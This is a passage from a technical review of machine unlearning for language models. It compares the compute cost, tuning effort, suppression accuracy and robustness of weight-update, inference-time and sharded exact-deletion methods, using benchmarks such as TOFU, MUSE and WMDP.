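| 20 *TOFU* authors | 1B | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 12.8 |
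| 20 *TOFU* authors | 3B | 3.3 | 15.4 | 3.8 | 23.9 | 38.2 |
| Harry Potter novels | 7B | 22.2 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 93.8 | 111.7 |
| BBC news | 7B | 59.4 | 102.8 | 47.2 | 119.3 | 133.5 |

On the 7B tasks, BLADE needed 19.3 GB of memory and NPO 79.2 GB, so adapters can save a lot of memory without saving time. Gradient ascent was usually the fastest method, but it destroyed nearly all the knowledge the model was supposed to keep on both 7B tasks. *ICU-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process images as well as text, also found gradient ascent the fastest. In its tests, one pass over a forget task took 20 seconds with gradient ascent, 300 with gradient difference and 831 with NPO.

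Some methods also need expensive data. Ye, Wang and colleagues point out that training on consistent invented answers requires calls to a language model, while gradient ascent and refusal training do not. They use 500 passages per person, so forgetting 200 people would take 100,000 passages, plus replacements for any that failed the consistency check.

### The search for settings

Before an update begins, a developer has to choose a learning rate, a number of passes and a weight for the retain term. In ordinary training, the loss gives some guidance, because a lower loss usually means a better model. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, found that this guidance fails in unlearning. They scored each model by its deviation from perfect forgetting and perfect retention:

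$$\text{DS}=100\sqrt{m_f^2+(1-m_r)^2}.$$

Here $m_f$ and $m_r$ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the model can still reproduce answers from the forget set and the retain set. A perfect result scores 0, while an untouched model that reproduces everything and a ruined model that reproduces nothing both score 100. During training, the loss kept moving in one direction while this score improved and then got worse. A developer who watches only the loss therefore can't tell when to stop, and has to test the finished model and try again.

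Yang and colleagues report that finding good settings took up to seven runs, and that moving to another dataset or model took six more. Under the same settings, for example, Qwen models lost more than Llama models did. The figure of seven is partly the researchers' choice, because they gave every method seven runs on *TOFU* to make the comparison fair. They also found that starting from the *TOFU* settings was generally quicker than starting afresh on WMDP and *MUSE*, so the settings transfer to some extent.

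Some methods may need less tuning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues kept seven of BLADE's nine settings the same on every benchmark. When they varied five settings one at a time, the combined score for forgetting and retention usually changed by no more than 0.07, although one value ruined the model on the Harry Potter task. This suggests that sensitivity to settings is a weakness of particular methods. However, BLADE's forgetting was easily undone, as one pass of fine-tuning on the *TOFU* forget set lowered its combined score by 69% on average.

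### Seven runs on a 3B model

Suppose a developer uses NPO to make Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 *TOFU* authors. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues, one run takes 31.2 minutes and a full evaluation 3.65 minutes. Seven runs with a full evaluation after each therefore take

$$7\times(31.2+3.65)\approx 244\ \text{minutes},$$

or about 4.1 hours. The developer can save a little by comparing the candidates on a single measure, which takes 0.11 minutes, and fully evaluating only the best one. The total is then

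$$7\times(31.2+0.11)+3.65\approx 223\ \text{minutes},$$

which matches the 3.71 GPU-hours that Yang and colleagues report. Training takes 98% of this time, so faster tests alone would hardly help.

### Averaging models to avoid more runs

Yang and colleagues replace most of the training runs with weighted averages of models. Their method, EfficientSoup, starts from the original model and two unlearned ones, which in the main experiments differ only in their random seed. It mixes the original weights $\theta_0$ with those of the better unlearned model, $\theta_1$:

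$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1 .$$

The program tests a few values of $t$, narrowing the range each time as in a binary search, and keeps the best mixture. It then mixes the result with the other unlearned model in the same way.

Averaging works when a run has gone too far. For example, if a model has a single weight that starts at 0 and would ideally end at 1, an aggressive run might move it to 1.4. Mixing with $t=0.5$ gives 0.7, and $t=0.75$ gives 1.05, which is close to the ideal. Without averaging, a developer would have to repeat the run with a lower learning rate or fewer passes. Averaging can't produce forgetting that neither run achieved, and it may not repair a model that has collapsed.

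In the 3B example, two runs, eight quick tests and one full evaluation take about 67 minutes instead of 223, which is 3.3 times faster. The resulting model also scored higher for forgetting and retention combined, with 7.29 out of 10 against 6.19 for the best of the seven runs. On WMDP and *MUSE*, where every comparison needed a full evaluation, the time fell by about 60%. Yang and colleagues report an overall speedup of 2.4 to 3.3 times.

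The saving comes almost entirely from training two models instead of seven, so a developer who would have stopped after three runs would save about a third of the time. It also depends on the tests being quick. If each test took as long as a training run, there would be ten steps of equal length instead of fourteen, and the process would be only 1.4 times faster.

Averaging may also make forgotten content easier to recover. It works only if models with weights between the original and unlearned ones perform well. In the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, relearning tended to succeed when this was true and when the unlearned weights were close to the original ones. Mixing in the original model brings them closer still. Yang and colleagues found that averaged models resisted jailbreaks and questions in other languages about as well as tuned ones did, but relearning tests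 gave mixed results. Choosing settings that withstand relearning would take more computation than any of these figures indicate, because each candidate would need its own round of fine-tuning.

### Larger models

The table gives the GPU-hours that Yang and colleagues report for forgetting 20 *TOFU* authors with Llama models of three sizes.

| Procedure | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, seven runs | 1.27 | 2.17 | 4.77 |
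| SimNPO, seven runs | 1.77 | 3.18 | 6.61 |
| NPO, seven runs | 2.44 | 3.71 | 8.41 |
| NPO, two runs and averaging | 0.73 | 1.12 | 2.50 |

NPO takes 2.3 times as much GPU time on the 8B model as on the 3B model, slightly less than the ratio of their sizes. Yang and colleagues tested nothing larger and list this among their limitations, so any figure for a frontier model is an extrapolation. If GPU time grew in proportion to size, seven NPO runs on a model with 400 billion weights would take about 420 GPU-hours. At eight bytes per weight, full fine-tuning would need at least 3,200 GB of memory, or forty 80-GB GPUs. Communication between them would add time, and a larger model might need more or fewer runs than a small one.

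### More requests, and batches of requests

The *TOFU* task already combines 20 people in one update, so multiplying 3.71 hours by the number of people who ask for deletion would be misleading. If training time is proportional to the size of the forget set, a run for one person takes about 1.6 minutes. A full evaluation still takes about 3.65 minutes, because it mostly tests what the model should keep. On these assumptions, handling 20 people with NPO on the 3B model takes the following number of GPU-hours.

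| | One batch of 20 | 20 separate updates |
|---|---|---|
| Seven runs for each update | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| Settings already known | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Batching saves evaluation time but not training time, because the program has to process every person's examples either way. Knowing the settings in advance saves more time than batching does.

Neither saving is guaranteed. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues compared BLADE with PDU, the strongest rival method on *MUSE*'s news articles. PDU's combined score fell from 0.58 to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and to 0.02 after two successive updates. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 with the larger forget set and through four successive updates. A developer using a method like PDU might have to search for new settings whenever the forget set grew or another request arrived, and might not find any that worked.

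### Testing and redeployment

The evaluations in these timings are much lighter than the tests a company would run before releasing a model. *TOFU*'s full evaluation takes minutes because its questions are short and cover little. A commercial model would also need tests of coding, other languages, safety and whatever else its customers rely on. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method will cost more when validation is more expensive.

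The work of redeployment is harder to estimate, since the timings don't cover anything after evaluation. A company has to copy the new weights to every server and rebuild any compressed versions. If it has fine-tuned the model for particular customers, it may have to repeat that work too. At two bytes per weight, an 8B model is a 16 GB file. An adapter like BLADE's, with about 0.2% as many weights as a 7B model, would be about 28 MB and much easier to distribute. Batching twenty updates also replaces twenty releases with one, so it probably saves more work in redeployment than in training.

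### When the cost is a good objection

Unlearning takes little compute compared with pretraining, even with many requests. Suppose 10,000 people a year ask for deletion, and a company processes their requests in batches of 20, with seven NPO runs on an 8B model per batch. The 500 batches would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, or 2.3% of the figure Eldan and Russinovich give for pretraining Llama-2-7B. The comparison is rough because the processors and models differ. Compute for both unlearning and pretraining rises with model size, so the share might be similar for a frontier model, but that is also an extrapolation.

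The objection is stronger when the unwanted content entered the model through fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues took about 300 minutes to fine-tune Llama-2-7B again on the retained *TOFU* data. Searching for NPO settings with seven runs of 58.2 minutes each would take 407 minutes. A developer who still had the earlier model and the data could therefore repeat the fine-tuning without the deleted examples in less time, and would get the retrained reference itself. Seven runs of SimNPO (192 minutes in total) or gradient difference (95 minutes) would still be faster than repeating the fine-tuning.

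A small organisation may also be unable to update a model because it has enough memory to run the model but not to train it. Adapters reduce this problem but leave the original weights unchanged. Methods that act only while the model is answering can avoid the training, but some add overhead to every query, about 20% in one example from *Divergence Decoding* (2026). An update that changes the weights directly adds no overhead to later queries, so it may use fewer resources overall if the model is heavily used.

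For a large developer, staff time and delay may matter more than GPU-hours. If each release needs two weeks of safety testing, saving two hours of training makes little difference. The developer then has a strong reason to wait and combine unlearning requests, though a legal deadline limits how long it can wait.

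## Leaving the weights alone and suppressing content at inference

Inference-time unlearning avoids both training and a new release by leaving the weights unchanged and intervening while the model answers each query. The intervention can act on the prompt, the activations, the next-token probabilities or the finished answer. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that such methods work on models already in service, in some cases without access to the weights, but do not guarantee that the information has left the model.

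### Acting on the prompt

The simplest method adds an instruction to every prompt, such as not to discuss Harry Potter. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that such instructions and simple filters could match fine-tuning. They took this partly as a sign that the tests needed improving, because a good test should distinguish a guardrail from a changed model, and did not conclude that guardrails solve the problem.

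In-context unlearning counteracts training by putting examples into the prompt. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) relies on a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples. To make a film review classifier forget a review labelled "positive", the prompt shows that review labelled "negative", adds other reviews with their correct labels, and ends with the review to classify. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that this tests classification and reveals little about knowledge, and that producing a wrong answer is not forgetting. The examples also take up space in every prompt, which limits how many unlearning requests the method can handle.

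Other methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model converts a prompt's tokens before its first layer. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) uses a classifier to detect prompts about the unwanted subject, then corrupts their embeddings. To see how a model reads corrupted prompts, the researchers asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct to repeat four prompts word for word. It repeated the clean versions exactly but could not repeat the corrupted ones, though it could still answer them. Soft prompting, a related method, trains a few extra embeddings to go with the user's prompt and leaves the model's weights frozen.

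*CURaTE* (2026) uses a sentence encoder, a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. When a deletion request arrives, the program stores its vector. It compares the vector of every later prompt with the stored ones and refuses to answer if any is close enough. A new request takes effect at once because it requires no work beyond storing its vector.

### How GUARD-IT changes activations

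Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, also use a sentence encoder to decide when to intervene, but their method, GUARD-IT, then changes the model's activations. Before deployment, the program makes three preparations:

1. It encodes every document in the forget set and groups the vectors into clusters by topic. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates the topics best.
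2. It runs each cluster's documents through the language model and averages their activations at one layer, about a quarter of the way up.
3. It computes the same average, $\mathbf{r}$, for the retain set.

When a user asks a question, the program encodes it and compares it with the centre of each cluster. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If no cluster reaches 0.55, the model answers as usual. Otherwise the program averages the stored activations of the matching clusters into a vector $\mathbf{p}$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain set:

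$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{p}-\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

It then scales $\mathbf{v}$ to the typical length of an activation, which gives $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$, subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it from the model's activation $\mathbf{h}$, and restores the original length:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\left(\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\right)\frac{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{h}-\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}.$$

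In a two-dimensional example, $\mathbf{r}$ lies along $(1,0)$, and $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ both equal $(3,4)$. Removing the part of $\mathbf{p}$ that lies along $\mathbf{r}$ leaves $(0,4)$, and scaling this to length 5 gives $(0,5)$. With $\alpha=0.2$, subtracting $\alpha$ times this vector from $\mathbf{h}$ gives $(3,3)$, and restoring the original length gives about $(3.54,3.54)$. The activation has turned by about 8 degrees. Turani and colleagues preserve its length because changing it can destabilise the later layers.

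Most of the protection for the model's other abilities comes from the similarity gate, the comparison that determines whether to intervene. Applying a single vector to every input, without the gate or the clusters, reduced the utility of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.60 to zero.

The steered answers are usually fluent but can be false. One invented author in *TOFU* has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. When asked how the parents' occupations had influenced the author, the steered 3B model gave the father's occupation as chef and the mother's as florist. The steered 8B model gave the correct occupations, so the suppression failed in that case.

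### GUARD-IT against 16 other methods

Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 12 methods that change the weights and four that do not, using *TOFU* and Llama models of three sizes. The table gives results for the 8B model. The combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and model utility. Fluency is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answers are not gibberish. UNDIAL updates the weights by training a model on its own predictions after adjusting their scores. CAST is another method that steers activations only under certain conditions.

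| Method | Combined score, 2 authors | Combined score, 10 authors | Fluency, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| SimNPO | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| CAST | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RMU | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Corrupted embeddings | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.86 |
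| Gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

GUARD-IT's advantage is consistency. It was the only method that achieved substantial forgetting while preserving the model's utility and producing fluent text for both forget sets on all three Llama models. But weight updates beat its combined score in several settings. UNDIAL did so for ten authors on the 3B and 8B models, and for both forget sets on a 2B Qwen model. CEU, another weight update, scored 0.62 for two authors on the 8B model, though its text was less fluent. UNDIAL was unreliable, however. For two authors on the 3B model, its forgetting score was only 0.08, compared with GUARD-IT's 0.66.

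With two authors to forget, GUARD-IT's behaviour was also statistically indistinguishable from the retrained reference's, with p-values of 0.77 on the 1B model and 0.92 on the 3B model. With ten authors, the difference was significant at the 0.05 threshold, with p-values of 0.0014 and 0.0043. On the BBC articles in *MUSE*, GUARD-IT suppressed too much, scoring 0.7 on questions about the forgotten articles, while the retrained reference scored 33.1. It did better on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, lowering accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5% while MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point.

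The gate also makes mistakes. On the 1B model with ten authors, it recognised 86% of questions about the forgotten authors, so about one in seven went to the unmodified model. When the researchers wrapped the questions in seven kinds of jailbreak, this fell to 74%. The gate wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated questions. The intervention can also be detected, because it makes the forgotten answers less probable than answers about people the model has never seen. An attacker who knows this and can measure the probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of answer with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

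To test repeated requests, Turani and colleagues split the ten authors' material into ten equal parts and unlearned them one after another. GUARD-IT's combined score was the same after the sixth, eighth and tenth rounds, at 0.62 on the 1B model and 0.61 on the 3B model. By the tenth round, the score had fallen to zero for half of the 16 combinations of weight update and model size. However, each test covered all ten authors, including those whose material had not yet been unlearned. GUARD-IT had already reached its final score by the sixth round, which suggests that it was suppressing answers about authors it had not yet been asked to forget. Turani and colleagues explain that the ten authors share topics, so the program found the same clusters in six parts as in ten.

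Preparation took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares this with the median training time, in minutes, of 15 versions of the weight updates. The updates needed two processors for the 8B model.

| Model | GUARD-IT, 2 authors | Weight updates, 2 authors | GUARD-IT, 10 authors | Weight updates, 10 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 7.0 |
| 3B | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
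| 8B | 6.0 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 85.3 |

GUARD-IT saved no time for two authors on the smaller models. It still takes less compute to tune, because changing $\alpha$ or the threshold requires only another evaluation, while adjusting a weight update requires another training run.

### A correction that should leave retained questions alone

Nullify, the method of Zhai and colleagues, uses no gate. For each of ten layers, it computes a matrix that turns the activation at the end of the prompt into a correction. They construct the matrix so that the correction is close to zero for every prompt in a set of questions to keep. For questions to forget, the correction pushes the activation from the state the model reaches with the true answer towards the one it reaches with "I don't know". Preparation and evaluation took 5.2 minutes for ten *TOFU* authors, less than half as long as the fastest full fine-tuning.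 When they disabled the part that protects retained questions, utility fell from 0.62 to 0.36 even at a gentle setting.

They also tried to extract the forgotten answers with about 11,200 prompts from six families of attack. On average, 9.5% of the responses contained the answer, the same as for the retrained reference and down from 39.1% before unlearning. But the results varied widely by type of prompt. Prompts that dictated how the reply should begin extracted the answer 22.2% of the time, against 8.7% for the reference, and plain questions did so 25.3% of the time, against 8.5%.

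### Acting on next-token probabilities

A developer can also correct the large model's predictions with two small ones. One helper, $p$, has learned the unwanted material and the other, $q$, has not. For each possible next token, *Divergence Decoding* adds the difference between the helpers' scores to the score of the large model $P$:

$$\hat{\ell}=\ell_P+\alpha\,(\ell_q-\ell_p).$$

The scores $\ell$ are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so this multiplies each probability by $(q/p)^{\alpha}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the next word after "Carmen Montenegro writes" has only three candidates:

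| | Historical | Romance | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model $P$ | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Helper $p$, trained on the author | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Helper $q$, not trained on the author | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Result with $\alpha=1$ | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Result with $\alpha=1.5$ | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Where the helpers agree, the large model's prediction hardly changes. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, use the same formula and show when it is exact. If the difference between the helpers is always $m$ times the difference between the large model and its retrained reference, setting $\alpha=1/m$ reproduces the reference's predictions, but real helpers meet this condition only roughly.

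Even so, *Divergence Decoding* reports good results. Its method scored 0.78 on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and utility when an 8B Llama model with 1B helpers had to forget 20 *TOFU* authors. The retrained reference model also scored 0.78, and the best ordinary weight updates, NPO and RMU, scored 0.67. The method was less effective at stopping the model from reciting news articles word for word. For that task, a table of three-word sequences could replace the helpers with almost no computation, but the table failed on *TOFU*.

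If the strength $\alpha$ is too large, the model behaves as if it had learned the opposite. *Divergence Decoding* gives the example of a bank that tests a trading strategy on a model whose outputs should not reflect knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis. If forecasters at the time put the chance of a recession at 20%, a model with too large an $\alpha$ might give a lower figure.

The main difficulty is finding a helper model that wasn't trained on the material. Suriyakumar and colleagues could test their method on news articles published after their models' training data ended, but not on the Harry Potter novels, because they had no suitable model that hadn't been trained on them. As a substitute, they used a model whose weights had already been updated to unlearn the novels. This worked better than the weight update alone, but only when the update was already fairly good, and it requires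 the training that the method was supposed to avoid.

The helpers must also split text into tokens the same way as the large model, or the program must translate between the two sets of tokens. With helpers from other model families, which needed this translation, the best combined score on *TOFU* was 0.59, below NPO's.

### Checking the finished answer

An output filter blocks or replaces the model's answer after it is finished. A filter that only searches the answer for a person's name is easy to build but misses many answers. If someone asks for Carmen Montenegro's genre and the model replies "historical fiction", the name appears only in the question, so the filter has to check both the question and the answer.

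*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a verifier, a program that judges whether an answer reveals what the model should have forgotten. If it does, the model tries again using the verifier's feedback. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate, without assuming a particular data distribution. The method uses it to limit the number of attempts and provide a guarantee about the result. Such guarantees normally require new questions to resemble the past cases, and someone trying to extract suppressed information will look for questions that don't. The verifier must also be approximately correct, which requires someone to specify what counts as a leak.

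### Do prompt methods really perform so badly?

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompt methods with four weight updates on a 3B Llama model. The table gives forget quality and model utility on *TOFU* for 20 authors. A method passes if its forget quality is above 0.05.

| Method | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
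| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| Alternate preference optimization | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| Soft prompts | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

The prompt methods passed when there were two authors to forget but failed when there were 20. The weight updates appeared to work much better, but adversarial questions about two forgotten authors still extracted the information in 73% to 84% of attempts, compared with 87.5% before unlearning.

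Turani and colleagues also found prompt methods weak, but the two comparisons disagree about weight updates. In Turani and colleagues' tests, NPO fell below the 0.05 threshold when removing two authors from a 3B Llama model. The comparisons disagree even more about corrupted embeddings, which scored 0.08 for forgetting on the 8B model in Turani and colleagues' tests but 0.69 in *Divergence Decoding*. *Divergence Decoding* searched for good settings and removed 20 authors instead of ten. A low score for a prompt method may therefore reflect poor settings.

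The measurements also penalize methods that only hide an answer. Forget quality and the forgetting score of Turani and colleagues both depend on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, regardless of what it writes. To show the effect, they kept GUARD-IT's gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. On the 1B model, the forgetting score for two authors was 0.13, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT. However, the model's answers still overlapped with the correct ones by 0.80, hardly less than before unlearning, which suggests that this small model often failed to follow the instruction. A program that returned a fixed refusal without consulting the model would avoid this problem and show users none of the answer, even if the model still assigned it a high probability.

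### When a charge on every query costs more than an update

Helpers make every answer more expensive. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so adding two helpers with $n$ weights each to a model with $N$ weights increases the computation by

$$\frac{2n}{N}.$$

For a 10B model with two 1B helpers, the estimated overhead is 20%. *Divergence Decoding* confirmed the estimate with more than 1,200 combinations of models. Users would hardly notice a delay, because the helpers can run on other processors at the same time as the main model. In most cases, answers took less than 0.1% longer.

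The alternative is to pay once. *Divergence Decoding* also describes distillation, which fine-tunes the large model until its own predictions match the corrected ones, after which the developer can discard the helpers. Training takes about six operations per weight and token. If the forget set has $d$ tokens and distillation makes $e$ passes through it, the single update costs $(6N+4n)\,ed$ operations, where $4n$ is for running the helpers during training. Keeping the helpers costs an extra $4n$ operations for every token served. The two costs are equal after

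$$I=ed\left(\frac{3N}{2n}+1\right)$$

tokens. Take the 10B model again, a forget set of 0.8 million tokens (the size of the news set in *MUSE*) and five passes. Then $ed$ is 4 million, the bracket is 16, and the break-even point is 64 million tokens.

If a typical query and its answer total 500 tokens, that is 128,000 queries. A company that handles 10,000 queries a day would reach this point in about 13 days, and one that handles a million in about three hours. If the developer needed seven training runs to find good settings, the smaller company would still reach it in three months. Helpers therefore save computation mainly for short projects, such as the bank's test of its trading strategy, or while a developer prepares an update.

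GUARD-IT needs far less computation per question because its encoder has only 22 million weights and reads only the question. If preparing it takes one run of the 10B model over the forget set and 1.6 million tokens of retained text, its total computation would stay below that of the same update until users had asked about 47 million questions of 100 tokens each. In-context unlearning adds much more computation per query. If its examples add 500 tokens to a 500-token query, they roughly double the computation, and each new request could add more.

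### Damage, data and rollback

Inference-time methods avoid the collateral damage of a weight update because the original abilities remain in the weights, but they can still harm the answers they act on. GUARD-IT's gate did equally well when Turani and colleagues replaced its encoder with a word-matching program, so it seems to recognise topics more than exact meanings. That is enough to separate Harry Potter from cookery, but a gate meant to block questions about Ilse Brandt, the fictional physiotherapist in Graz, might also react to questions about her colleagues.

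Inference-time methods also need data. GUARD-IT uses a forget set and a retain set, Nullify needs a set of questions to keep, and the decoding methods need text to train the helpers. The forget set also has to resemble what the model learned. When Turani and colleagues computed GUARD-IT's vectors from paraphrased documents, the suppression weakened. *CURaTE* needs the least data because a request can serve as its own description, but the request still has to describe the right person.

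Rollback is much easier than with weight updates. Switching off the intervention restores the original model exactly, and a developer can weaken the intervention without any training. Undoing a single request is slightly harder with GUARD-IT, because one cluster may combine several people's documents and the program must recompute it without that request's documents. New requests also require the accumulated forget set, so the developer has to keep the documents it promised to forget. Turani and colleagues warn that even the stored vectors need protection, because they are derived from the forgotten data.

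### Released weights, legal erasure and hosted services

All these methods leave the information in the weights, so they are unsuitable as the only protection for a model that anyone can download. Whoever downloads it can run it without the gate, the helpers or the filter. Turani and colleagues therefore recommend GUARD-IT for models whose weights stay private, and as a complement to removal when a developer releases the weights.

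Suppression may not be enough for legal erasure, because the Munich ruling on memorised lyrics and the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymity both cover the model itself as well as its answers. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution against presenting their method as permanent deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds that suppression methods produce no unlearned weights, so the model's parameters contain no evidence of deletion to audit.

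A distilled model has new weights. *Divergence Decoding* found that it resisted repeated attempts to draw out the forgotten answers about as well as the retrained reference did. Those attempts used only questions, so they do not show whether brief fine-tuning would bring the answers back.

On a hosted service, users can't switch the intervention off, and most can't see probabilities or activations. If someone wants a chatbot to stop giving out their address, reliable suppression achieves most of what they want. The remaining risks are questions that the gate misses, configuration errors that disable it, and employees or intruders who obtain the weights. Turani and colleagues describe requests to remove memorised content as routine for deployed models, but their experiments use research benchmarks and don't show how commercial providers respond to such requests.

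## Deleting by training part of the model again

Suppressing content at inference leaves it in the weights. A developer can instead plan for deletion before training, by limiting how much of the model each example can affect. To delete an example, the developer repeats only the affected part of the training without that example. This is exact deletion, because the same procedure could have produced the resulting model if the developer had never had the example.

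### Shards and slices

The best-known design is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, developed for classifiers. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models share nothing during training.
2. Each shard consists of slices. Its model trains on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and the program saves the weights before adding each new slice.
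3. To classify an input, the models vote.
4. To delete an example, the developer loads the weights saved before its slice and repeats the training from there without it. The models for the other shards stay as they are.

With 20 shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the work of a full retraining. Slicing reduces that work by at most another third on average, because the later stages train on the most data and nearly every deletion affects them.

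The saving shrinks when a developer processes many requests together. If $K$ requests fall at random on $S$ shards, the expected share of the data that needs retraining is approximately

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)^{K}.$$

With 20 shards, the average share that must be retrained is 5% for one request, and 40% for ten, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60 if the requests are handled together. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that the advantage over full retraining disappears beyond about three requests per shard. Handling the 60 requests one at a time would keep each response quick, but the total work would equal about three full trainings.

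Using more shards reduces the computation needed for deletion but makes the models less accurate, since each learns from less data. Even on simple tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five percentage points. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single model had the right label among its top five guesses 92.9% of the time. Sharding lowered this by 16 points on average when the models' answers were combined by voting, and by 12 when their probabilities were averaged.

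*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the guarantee also assumes deletion requests don't depend on the published models. They may, because someone might ask for deletion after seeing what a model reveals about them. The choice of what to delete then carries information about the old models into the new ones. Drawing the shards independently, so that they can overlap, allows a guarantee for such requests too.

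### Why this suits fine-tuning better than pretraining

A developer who pretrained a language model this way would have to train 20 models, each on a twentieth of the text, and run all of them for every token generated. Voting is also designed for choosing a label, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace it for other tasks. For generating synthetic data, it pooled the samples from all the models. Pooled samples would not form one coherent reply to a question. Averaging the models' next-token probabilities would produce one, but would still require running every model.

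Copies of someone's address in web text may be scattered over many shards, so one person's deletion request can count as dozens. A company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records can avoid this by putting each customer's records in a single shard.

Qiu and colleagues find that most existing methods of this kind start from an already trained base model and can delete only the data added later. The developer can then freeze the base model and train only small adapters, which take little space to store even in many versions.

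*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes S³T, a method that can usually delete data without retraining. S³T trains an adapter in the model's last layer on the first slice of the training data. It then freezes that adapter, trains one in the layer below on the first two slices, and continues down the layers in the same way. The third adapter therefore depends only on slices 1 to 3. If someone asks to delete an example from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones.

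A deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, so the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders. With four slices, each version below keeps these slices after a deletion from slice 1 and then another from slice 2.

| Order of training | Left after the first deletion | Left after the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | none | none |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
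| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |

The system always uses the version with the most slices left, which is the fourth version after one deletion and the third after two. With as many orders as slices, the system can already handle the most deletions possible before it needs complete retraining. Adding more orders only makes it more likely that a good version survives.

Training this way did little harm to language models. After instruction tuning, Llama-2-7B scored 43.6% on MMLU with S³T and 43.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 13B model scored 51.6% and 51.8%, respectively. The deletion timings come from an image classifier, where 1,000 requests took 2.8 times as long with SISA as with S³T, and 25 times as long with full retraining. S³T requires several rounds of fine-tuning before the model goes into service. Each deletion also discards everything else the model learned from that slice,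 so performance declines between retrainings.

Other designs keep the deletable data out of the weights. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) mentions LMEraser, which divides private data among separately trained prompts, and a method by Muresanu and others that replaces fine-tuning with examples placed in the prompt. Removing an example from the prompt deletes it exactly, because no weight depended on it. As with in-context unlearning, though, the examples add computation to every query.

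### Subtracting what an earlier checkpoint would have learned

A developer who didn't separate the data may still have checkpoints from before the model saw them. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, use these to estimate what the unwanted data did to the weights. They take an earlier checkpoint $\theta_0$, fine-tune it on the forget set to get $\theta_1$, and subtract the difference from the final model $\theta_D$:

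$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_D-\alpha\,(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If a retain set is available, the method, called model state arithmetic (MSA), also adds a similar vector computed from that set. MSA is an approximation, because the same text can change an early model and a late one differently.

MSA did well at restoring what a model had known before. In one test, training Llama-3.1-8B on false statements about well-known people and things lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. MSA raised it to 64.0%, while NPO raised it only to 48.5% and gradient difference lowered it further, to 26.1%. The results on *TOFU* were less complete. After OLMo-2-7B unlearned 20 authors, GPT-4o compared its answers with the retrained reference model's answer, the true answer and several wrong ones. The reference model's answer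 was the closest match 42% of the time with MSA, 30% with NPO and 8% with RMU.

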